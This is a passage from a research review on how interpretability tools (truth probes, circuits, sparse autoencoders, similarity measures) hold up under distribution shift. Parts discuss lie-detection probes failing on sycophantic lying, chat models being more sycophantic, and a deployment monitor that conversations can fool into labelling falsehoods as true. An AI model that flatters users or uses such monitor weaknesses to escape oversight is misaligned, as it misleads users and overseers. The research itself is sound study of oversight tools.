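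### General and specific directions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth instead of the wording. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five types of statement:

- Definitional: "A triangle has three sides."
- Empirical: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level."
- Logical: conclusions that follow from stated premises.
- Fictional: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor."
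- Ethical: judgements about whether an action is wrong.

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own type and worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts.

The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. To test sycophantic lying, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They counted a lie when the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. To test expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then counted as a lie because the user expected a false one.

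The labels for the second result reverse the facts, so a probe that still tracked factual truth perfectly would score 0, and one that tracked compliance with the user's request would score 1. The actual score was near 0.55, which fits neither. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it had partly learned to treat falsehood as honesty.

A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues infer that the model has some directions that work for nearly every kind of truth, some that work for a few kinds and some that work for only one. A probe trained on one kind of truth picks up a mixture of these directions, which may transfer to some kinds and fail on others.

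To find both general and domain-specific truth directions, one study trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process on what remained. After removing the general directions, it still found directions that worked in one domain but were barely better than chance in the others.

Success across all domains doesn't prove that the model has one shared feature. A probe could add up a different detector for each domain, as with the separate neurons for the left and right eye. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility. Adding domain-specific directions to the activations of a smaller Llama model raised the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while adding the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The general direction may therefore be something a probe can assemble but that has no role of its own in producing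 answers.

### Comparing the directions

The angle between two probes is a poor guide to whether one will work in the other's domain. Suppose two directions are (1, 10) and (1, −10). They point almost opposite ways, with a cosine similarity of −0.98. If the second neuron's activations hardly vary, however, both probes depend almost entirely on the first neuron and give nearly the same ranking. Ying and colleagues account for this with

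similarity = φ_AᵀΣφ_B / √(φ_AᵀΣφ_A × φ_BᵀΣφ_B),

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. If the two neurons are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 0.0001, the similarity becomes 0.99/1.01, or 0.98.

This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Its success is partly due to its formula, which equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe whose scores closely follow those of a nearly perfect probe must also do well. The result still shows that nearly perpendicular probes are weak evidence that a model has separate concepts of truth.

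### The effect of training a model to chat

Post-training, which teaches a pretrained language model to follow instructions and hold conversations, seems to make the model represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the pretrained versions of Llama's 70- and 8-billion-parameter models, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions.

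Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the comparison doesn't establish a cause. The Qwen models showed the same pattern only when the researchers constrained the probes' weights more strongly. Even in the pretrained models, 0.74 would be too low for a reliable lie detector.

### How far do the two studies conflict?

The brittleness study and the spectrum study conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they changed different things. In the brittleness study, Haller and colleagues kept the facts the same and damaged or rearranged the text. The spectrum study's five kinds of truth vary widely in subject, but most of the statements are short, clean English sentences that one language model wrote. A model could have a truth direction that works for any subject and still fail to use it when a sentence is hard to read.

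A probe trained on definitions works better on facts about fictional characters than it should if models recognised truth only from wording close to their training text. That transfer is evidence for something more abstract than familiar phrasing. But the spectrum study can't show that this feature survives typing errors, and its probes' failures on lying show that changing the context can break a probe even when the sentences are readable.

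The two studies also used different tests. The spectrum study found evidence of transfer with frozen probes, while the brittleness study found evidence of decline with retrained ones. Applying the same rewordings to all five kinds of truth, with both frozen and retrained probes, would show whether general directions hold up better than specific ones. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) still describes transfer between datasets as challenging.

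### Longer inputs and conversations

A probe can fail on longer text even when the model encodes the same information at each token. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect misuse and found that the probes lost accuracy on long inputs and multi-turn conversations. One cause is how a probe combines its token scores. If ten tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.1 over 100 tokens but 0.0001 over 100,000. Using the highest score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long harmless texts. Better ways of combining scores solved much of the length problem without training on long inputs, though multi-turn conversations remained difficult.

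Conversations can also change the activations themselves. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 3 that it was "opposite day" and gave it examples of reversed answers. True and false answers then changed places along the direction for factuality. The same reversal happened along a direction for ethics.

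The researchers trained a factuality probe on both normal and opposite-day examples, to find a direction that opposite-day prompts couldn't reverse. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and another in which it makes claims about chakras and calls itself a god. The probe still classified answers about basic science correctly, but it reversed true and false for answers about the topic under discussion. A science-fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adapts to a role that the conversation implies.

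The conversation about chakras is the clearer case, because the right answers about consciousness are open to dispute. In both conversations, a monitor whose self-test used basic science questions would appear to be working while labeling false statements about the topic as true.

### A direction that survives a change of style

Directions for other concepts can carry over to new kinds of input better than directions for truth do. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) tests whether DINOv3, an image model, encodes the positions of animals in the same directions across two visual styles. Probes trained on one style and tested on the other predicted the positions with correlations of 0.68 to 0.84. On an untrained network, the correlations were near zero or negative. Averaged over all the properties tested, pretraining improved the correlation about as much between styles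 (by 0.42) as within a style (by 0.41).

An animal's position is a simpler property than the truth of a sentence, and a probe may detect it without any feature for how the animal's parts are arranged. The experiment also subtracted each style's average activations before testing, which requires sample images in the new style. Even then, the predictions were so badly scaled that they were much worse than guessing the average position every time. The probe could rank positions in the new style, but its numerical predictions needed recalibrating. Mishra and colleagues had the same problem with truth. For one language model, the best threshold for calling a statement true ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the four writing styles.

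## When a feature seems unstable, is the model or the measuring tool at fault?

If a probe for wolves fails on sketches, the network may have no stable feature for wolves, or the probe may have learned a poor direction from photographs. A method can also make a feature seem stable when it isn't, by finding the same shortcut every time. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how much a method's results vary when the network doesn't change.

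### Circuits that change with the examples

Circuit discovery starts from a set of examples, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles, and looks for the parts of a network that matter most for them. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats the resulting circuit as an estimate from a sample and finds that it is noisy. Redrawing the examples at random from the same data changed the circuit, even though the network and the task stayed the same.

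*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes this noise from real variation in the model. An improved discovery method substantially reduced the changes caused by redrawing the examples. Rewording the prompts also changed the circuit, but the paper attributes this to the model, which tends to use different circuits for different prompt templates. The model therefore does one task in several ways, as it would if its representations were fractured.

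Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to remove the noise by keeping only the parts of a circuit that don't depend on a few particular examples. Their method has four steps:

1. Delete each example at random with probability p_del. The main image experiments used 0.6, which left about 20 of 50 photographs.
2. Run an ordinary discovery method on the remaining examples. Here, it scored each neuron's relevance to the class and kept the highest-scoring share of each layer.
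3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each neuron appears in the circuit.
4. Keep a neuron if its chance of appearing is almost certainly above a threshold τ, usually 0.95. Reject it if its chance of not appearing is above τ, and abstain otherwise.

The certified circuit contains only the neurons that the last step keeps. The method also works on connections between parts of a network instead of neurons.

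Suppose someone now swaps r of the examples for others. With probability p_del^r, a random deletion removes all r of them, and the old and new sets leave exactly the same examples. The swap can therefore lower a neuron's chance of appearing by at most 1 − p_del^r. A neuron that started above τ will still appear more often than not if τ − (1 − p_del^r) is at least 0.5. Solving for r gives the certified radius,

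r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The same radius covers adding and removing examples. If τ is 0.95 and p_del is 0.9, log 0.55 / log 0.9 is about 5.67, so r = 5.

In this case, five swaps could lower a neuron's chance of appearing from 95% to 54%. That is still a majority but far below the 95% needed for certification, so a new run on the edited examples might abstain on the neuron. Anani and colleagues state that the whole certified circuit stays unchanged, but they prove only the weaker result about majorities.

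A higher deletion rate gives a larger radius but leaves fewer examples for each run. The main image results use a radius of 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one photograph in 50. It covers edits to the set of examples used to find the circuit, not shifts in the inputs the network receives later. Anani and colleagues separately tested by experiment whether the circuits work on unfamiliar images.

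### Certified circuits on shifted images

The researchers found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50. They switched off every neuron outside a circuit and measured how often the network still gave the right class. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that people chose because classifiers got them wrong. OOD-CV shows objects in unusual poses, settings and weather. ImageNet-O shows objects from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each test, the table uses the circuit size that gave the highest accuracy.

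| Test images | Accuracy, whole network | Accuracy, ordinary circuit | Accuracy, certified circuit | Neurons in ordinary circuit | Neurons in certified circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| Blurred ImageNet photographs | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% | 98% | 70% | 42% |

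These accuracies are easy to misread because each circuit is tested only on images of its own class. If switching off everything outside the crocodile circuit made the network answer "crocodile" to every image, the circuit would score 100%. This probably helps explain how a circuit can score 94% on photographs when the whole network gets only 7% of them right.

The ImageNet-O result suggests the same thing, since none of the 1,000 possible answers is correct for those images. A circuit that gives the expected class for 98% of them is accepting objects that only resemble the class. Ordinary circuits have the same advantage, though perhaps less of it. Running each circuit on images of other classes would show how much of the improvement is real.

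The overlap between circuits is better evidence. Anani and colleagues rediscovered each circuit using the shifted images, then divided the number of neurons in both the original and rediscovered circuits by the number in either. The median overlap was higher for certified circuits than for ordinary ones, and the overlap varied less from class to class, with the largest gains on OOD-CV and ImageNet-A. The exception was ImageNet-O, where the overlap varied widely for both kinds of circuit. This is understandable, because a network is less likely to use the same neurons for different objects.

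Circuit size can't explain the higher overlap. Two random selections of 70% of the neurons would have an overlap of about 54%, while two selections of 34% would have only about 20%, so chance alone would give the larger, ordinary circuits more overlap. Some of the apparent change between familiar and shifted images therefore came from the discovery method rather than the network. This evidence comes mainly from convolutional networks. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, certification changed the best accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

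Abstaining can also hide a fault in the model. In the circuit for digital watches, the neurons that certification removed responded mostly to hands and wrists. These neurons might appear in the circuit only some of the time because only some photographs show a wrist, but the network could still rely on the wrist whenever it is visible. Removing them makes it clearer what represents a watch, but gives a less complete account of how the network recognises one.

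### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem, because their dictionaries depend on the random weights they start from. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The SAEs received the same activations in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. Each had a dictionary of 16,384 features and used 64 at a time.

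A feature counted as recurring in another SAE if one of that SAE's features pointed in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of features were classed as stable because they recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% were classed as unstable because they recurred in at most 5%.

A language model then described what each feature responded to. Among the descriptions that predicted a feature's activity well, the word "phrase" appeared in 32.0% of those for stable features and 4.1% of those for unstable ones. "Substring" appeared in 11.3% of those for stable features and 38.9% of those for unstable ones. For example, some stable features responded to reflexive pronouns, expressions of purpose or words related to peace, while some unstable ones responded to words starting with "Tro" or containing "cran". Stable features were therefore more abstract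 on average, but many may still be local, because a phrase is only a few neighbouring words.

The unstable features also had less influence on the model. Because they were active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable features still degraded the SAE's reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions much less.

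Even so, an unstable feature isn't necessarily noise, because two SAEs can describe the same part of the activation space with different directions. For example, one SAE might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so all six features would count as unmatched.

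Something like this seems to happen in GPT-2. The space spanned by one SAE's unstable features closely matched the space spanned by another's. But that space's effective dimension was about 60% of the layer's, so chance alone would produce considerable overlap. Gerasimov and colleagues also made artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed but found the 20 in the plane inconsistently. This shows the mechanism can make features unstable, but not that it accounts for all the unstable features in GPT-2.

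The type of SAE also affects how many features are unstable, which is the clearest sign that the tool is partly at fault. On the same layer of GPT-2, 3.4% of features were unstable in a type that learns an activation threshold for each feature, compared with 9.8% in the main type, and it reconstructed the activations almost as well. In an older type, only 0.3% were unstable, but its reconstructions were noticeably worse.

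### More data and crowded features

An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately before its individual features become reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million.

An SAE feature has one direction for detecting it and another for reconstructing the activations. The researchers counted a feature as recovered only if both directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the 500-million-token SAE. The table gives the results for Google's Gemma-2-2B.

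| Type of SAE | 5 million tokens | 25 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features | 2.20% | 16.94% | 28.86% |
| ReLU, which penalises the total activity of its features | 28.42% | 41.13% | 47.26% |

By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to that of the 500-million-token SAE. A researcher who checked only reconstruction therefore could not tell that most of the individual features might change with more data.

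These percentages should be compared with the match rate between two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens from different seeds, which wouldn't be perfect either. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe in detail, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights, so the experiment probably measures agreement across amounts of data, not across seeds. More data may not eliminate the instability, since the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% when Gerasimov and colleagues extended training to 10 billion tokens.

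Training many SAEs to find out which features recur takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of stability within a single SAE. They trained three SAEs from different seeds on Pythia-70m, a smaller model in the same family as Pythia-1B, using a billion tokens. They measured each feature's crowding, which is its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

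Isolated features recurred less often than those in crowded regions. The researchers had expected the reverse, because a crowded region leaves more freedom to choose different directions. Crowding alone separated stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for how often a feature was active. Combining six such measurements raised the AUROC to 0.869.

A feature in a crowded region might seem to recur in another SAE just because that SAE has many features nearby. To check this, Lim and colleagues compared when the features were active. A stable feature's activity had a median correlation of 0.90 with its match in another SAE, but at most 0.03 with the second-best match. The agreement was even closer in the most crowded regions, so most matches seem to be genuine.

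Lim and colleagues didn't test whether matched features have the same effect on the model. They also gave all their SAEs the data in the same order, which probably made the features easier to match. The result also depended heavily on how many features the SAE used at a time. For the same language model, about 64% of features were stable when the SAE used 64 at a time, but only 3.4% were when it used 256. Most features in the 256-feature case were almost never active, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

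### Why agreement between SAEs isn't stability under shift

These seed comparisons keep the network and the kind of text fixed, so agreement between SAEs shows that a feature reliably describes one network's activity on familiar inputs. If an image network relies on snow to recognise wolves, every SAE trained on its activations may find the same shortcut.

An SAE feature can also vary across seeds even when the network's own representation is stable under shift. In the example with three directions, the network might use the same three-dimensional space for photographs and sketches, while SAEs trained with different seeds divide that space differently. A test of stability under shift would identify a feature using familiar inputs, then check whether it still tracks the same property on altered ones.

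Tests of this kind on language models haven't favoured SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes that use SAE features with logistic regression, a standard linear probe, on the original activations. On eight shifted test sets, which included translated text and altered names, the probes on the original activations generally did better.

But *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) explains that a linear probe can also fail on a new combination of features when the information is still there. This happens when a layer has more features than dimensions. Suppose it has two neurons and three features, with directions A = (0.71, 0.71), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1), and each feature is either fully on or off. If B and C never occur together in training, a probe can detect A by adding the two neurons' activations and checking whether the sum exceeds 1.2. The sum is 1.42 for A alone,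 1 for B or C alone, and 0 when all three are off. When B and C do occur together without A, the sum is 2, so the probe wrongly detects A.

When B and C occur together, the activations are (1, 1) and the sum is 2, so the probe wrongly reports A. No linear probe can get every case right, because (0.71, 0.71) lies on the line between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and only the middle point should get a "yes". A nonlinear method could distinguish all these cases. The paper recommends working out a small set of active features separately for each input, instead of using an SAE's fixed formula.

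### SAE features and unfamiliar images

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, report better results for SAEs on images. They trained SAEs on the final activations that three image models produced for ImageNet photographs. For each model, they then trained one linear classifier on the SAE's features and another on the original activations.

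They tested the classifiers on new photographs (ImageNet-V2), sketches, ImageNet-A and a collection of artistic renditions. The table gives the accuracies.

| Input to the classifier | New photographs | Sketches | ImageNet-A | Renditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 activations | 75.0% | 62.2% | 58.2% | 75.2% |
| DINOv2 SAE features | 75.5% | 63.4% | 61.8% | 66.3% |
| CLIP activations | 70.2% | 53.5% | 42.1% | 57.5% |
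| CLIP SAE features | 72.5% | 53.8% | 39.6% | 55.8% |
| ResNet activations | 68.6% | 28.8% | 5.0% | 27.3% |
| ResNet SAE features | 66.4% | 25.4% | 2.6% | 23.2% |

Olson and colleagues conclude that SAE features improve out-of-distribution generalisation, but accuracy rose in only 5 of the 12 comparisons. DINOv2 improved on three of the four test sets but lost almost nine points on renditions, so its average fell from 67.6% to 66.7%. The researchers acknowledge that more tuning might have raised the scores of the classifiers trained on the original activations.

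They also list four methods that adjust a pretrained model's own weights. All four did better on renditions than DINOv2 with an SAE, scoring between 69.8% and 77.1%. But their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was about ten points lower than DINOv2's, so comparing them with DINOv2 is a poor test of what the SAE adds.

An SAE can't add information about an image that the original activations lack. The gains on ImageNet-A and the losses on renditions must therefore come from how the SAE presents the existing information to the classifier, and from what it leaves out. The image model is the same in both cases, so an accuracy of 58% or 62% partly reflects the SAE.

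### Similarity measures favour easy features

Representational similarity analysis and centred kernel alignment don't require a researcher to choose a feature in advance, but they have their own bias. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two unrelated properties of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, a larger version of the two-pixel problem.

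The networks learned to report both the easy and the hard property perfectly, but the easy one accounted for much more of the variation in their activations. Training the networks on the hard property first narrowed the gap without closing it. Changing the activations along the direction for either property could flip every answer about that property without altering the answers about the other.

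To see why this distorts measures of similarity, suppose a network represents an easy property, e, and a hard one, h, as the activations (3e, h), where each property is +1 or −1. Both can be read perfectly from the activations, but e accounts for 90% of the variation. The squared distance between two inputs is 36 if they differ only in e, 4 if they differ only in h, and 40 if they differ in both.

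A network that represents only e at the same strength has distances of 36, 0 and 36, which have a correlation of 0.99 with the first network's distances. A network that represents only h has distances of 0, 4 and 4, and the correlation is −0.41. The first network therefore looks almost identical to one that lacks the hard feature and quite unlike one that represents only that feature.

Lampinen and colleagues found such reversals in trained networks. Two networks that both computed hard properties could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. *Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up, describes the same effect. Methods that keep only the main directions of variation have a related problem. With two directions, one network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy property, but it stayed at chance on the hard one until the researchers kept at least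 four.

The bias doesn't always favour the easiest feature. In ResNets trained to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object, shape accounted for the most variation, although the networks learned it most slowly. When the images contained three objects and the task changed, colour and texture accounted for more than shape.

This weakens several conclusions about what networks have in common. Two networks may look similar while sharing only the easy features, or look different while still sharing a hard one. Gröger and colleagues' correction for chance similarity doesn't solve this, because shared easy features are a real similarity. The same problem weakens Kempf and colleagues' finding that doodles had unusual middle-layer representations, although their comparison of circuits supports it separately.

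The bias also matters for the finding that ResNet-50 groups anagram images by their shared pieces, since strong local features could hide a weak feature for how the pieces are arranged. But the network's low Configural Shape Score doesn't depend on a similarity measure, so it remains good evidence that ResNet-50 makes little use of arrangement. For the same reason, the bias doesn't affect the experiment in which Yang and colleagues froze early layers and retrained the rest.

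Similarity measures can sometimes be corrected. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that duplicated features and unequal scaling affect both measures even when they make no difference to the task. It describes adjustments that remove these effects and reveal the structure the task requires.

### Checks that separate the tool from the model

Suppose a probe for the shape of a wolf works on photographs but fails on sketches. Four checks can help to locate the fault.

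| Check | Result that suggests a fault in the tool | Result that suggests a fault in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain the probe on sketches | The new probe works | The new probe also fails |
| Change the feature's activations and observe the answer | The feature still controls the network's answers on sketches | It controls the answers only on photographs |
| Repeat with other examples and seeds | Results vary although the network is the same | The same failure occurs every time |
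| Compare with a simple baseline | A simpler method succeeds | Every method fails |

No single check can show whether the model or the probe is at fault. A retrained probe may succeed by using a new shortcut, such as the way artists draw fur, so the intervention is also necessary. It may also fail because a linear probe can't read the feature, as in the example with two neurons and three features. If the network's answers on sketches change only when the researcher intervenes along the retrained probe's direction, the feature's direction has moved, as can happen with truth probes.

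Repeating the measurement requires changing one source of randomness at a time. Changing the examples or the SAE seed tests the tool, while training the network from several seeds tests whether the feature is typical of the training recipe. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) shows that a single run can mislead. Probes were trained on ten different splits of the training data to detect whether a question was answerable. The probes' accuracy on unfamiliar datasets varied strongly between splits, although the language model never changed.

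An untrained network is also a useful baseline. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and a language model could still write descriptions that predicted when many of the features would be active. But very few of those features recurred across seeds, so comparing seeds revealed a problem that the descriptions did not.
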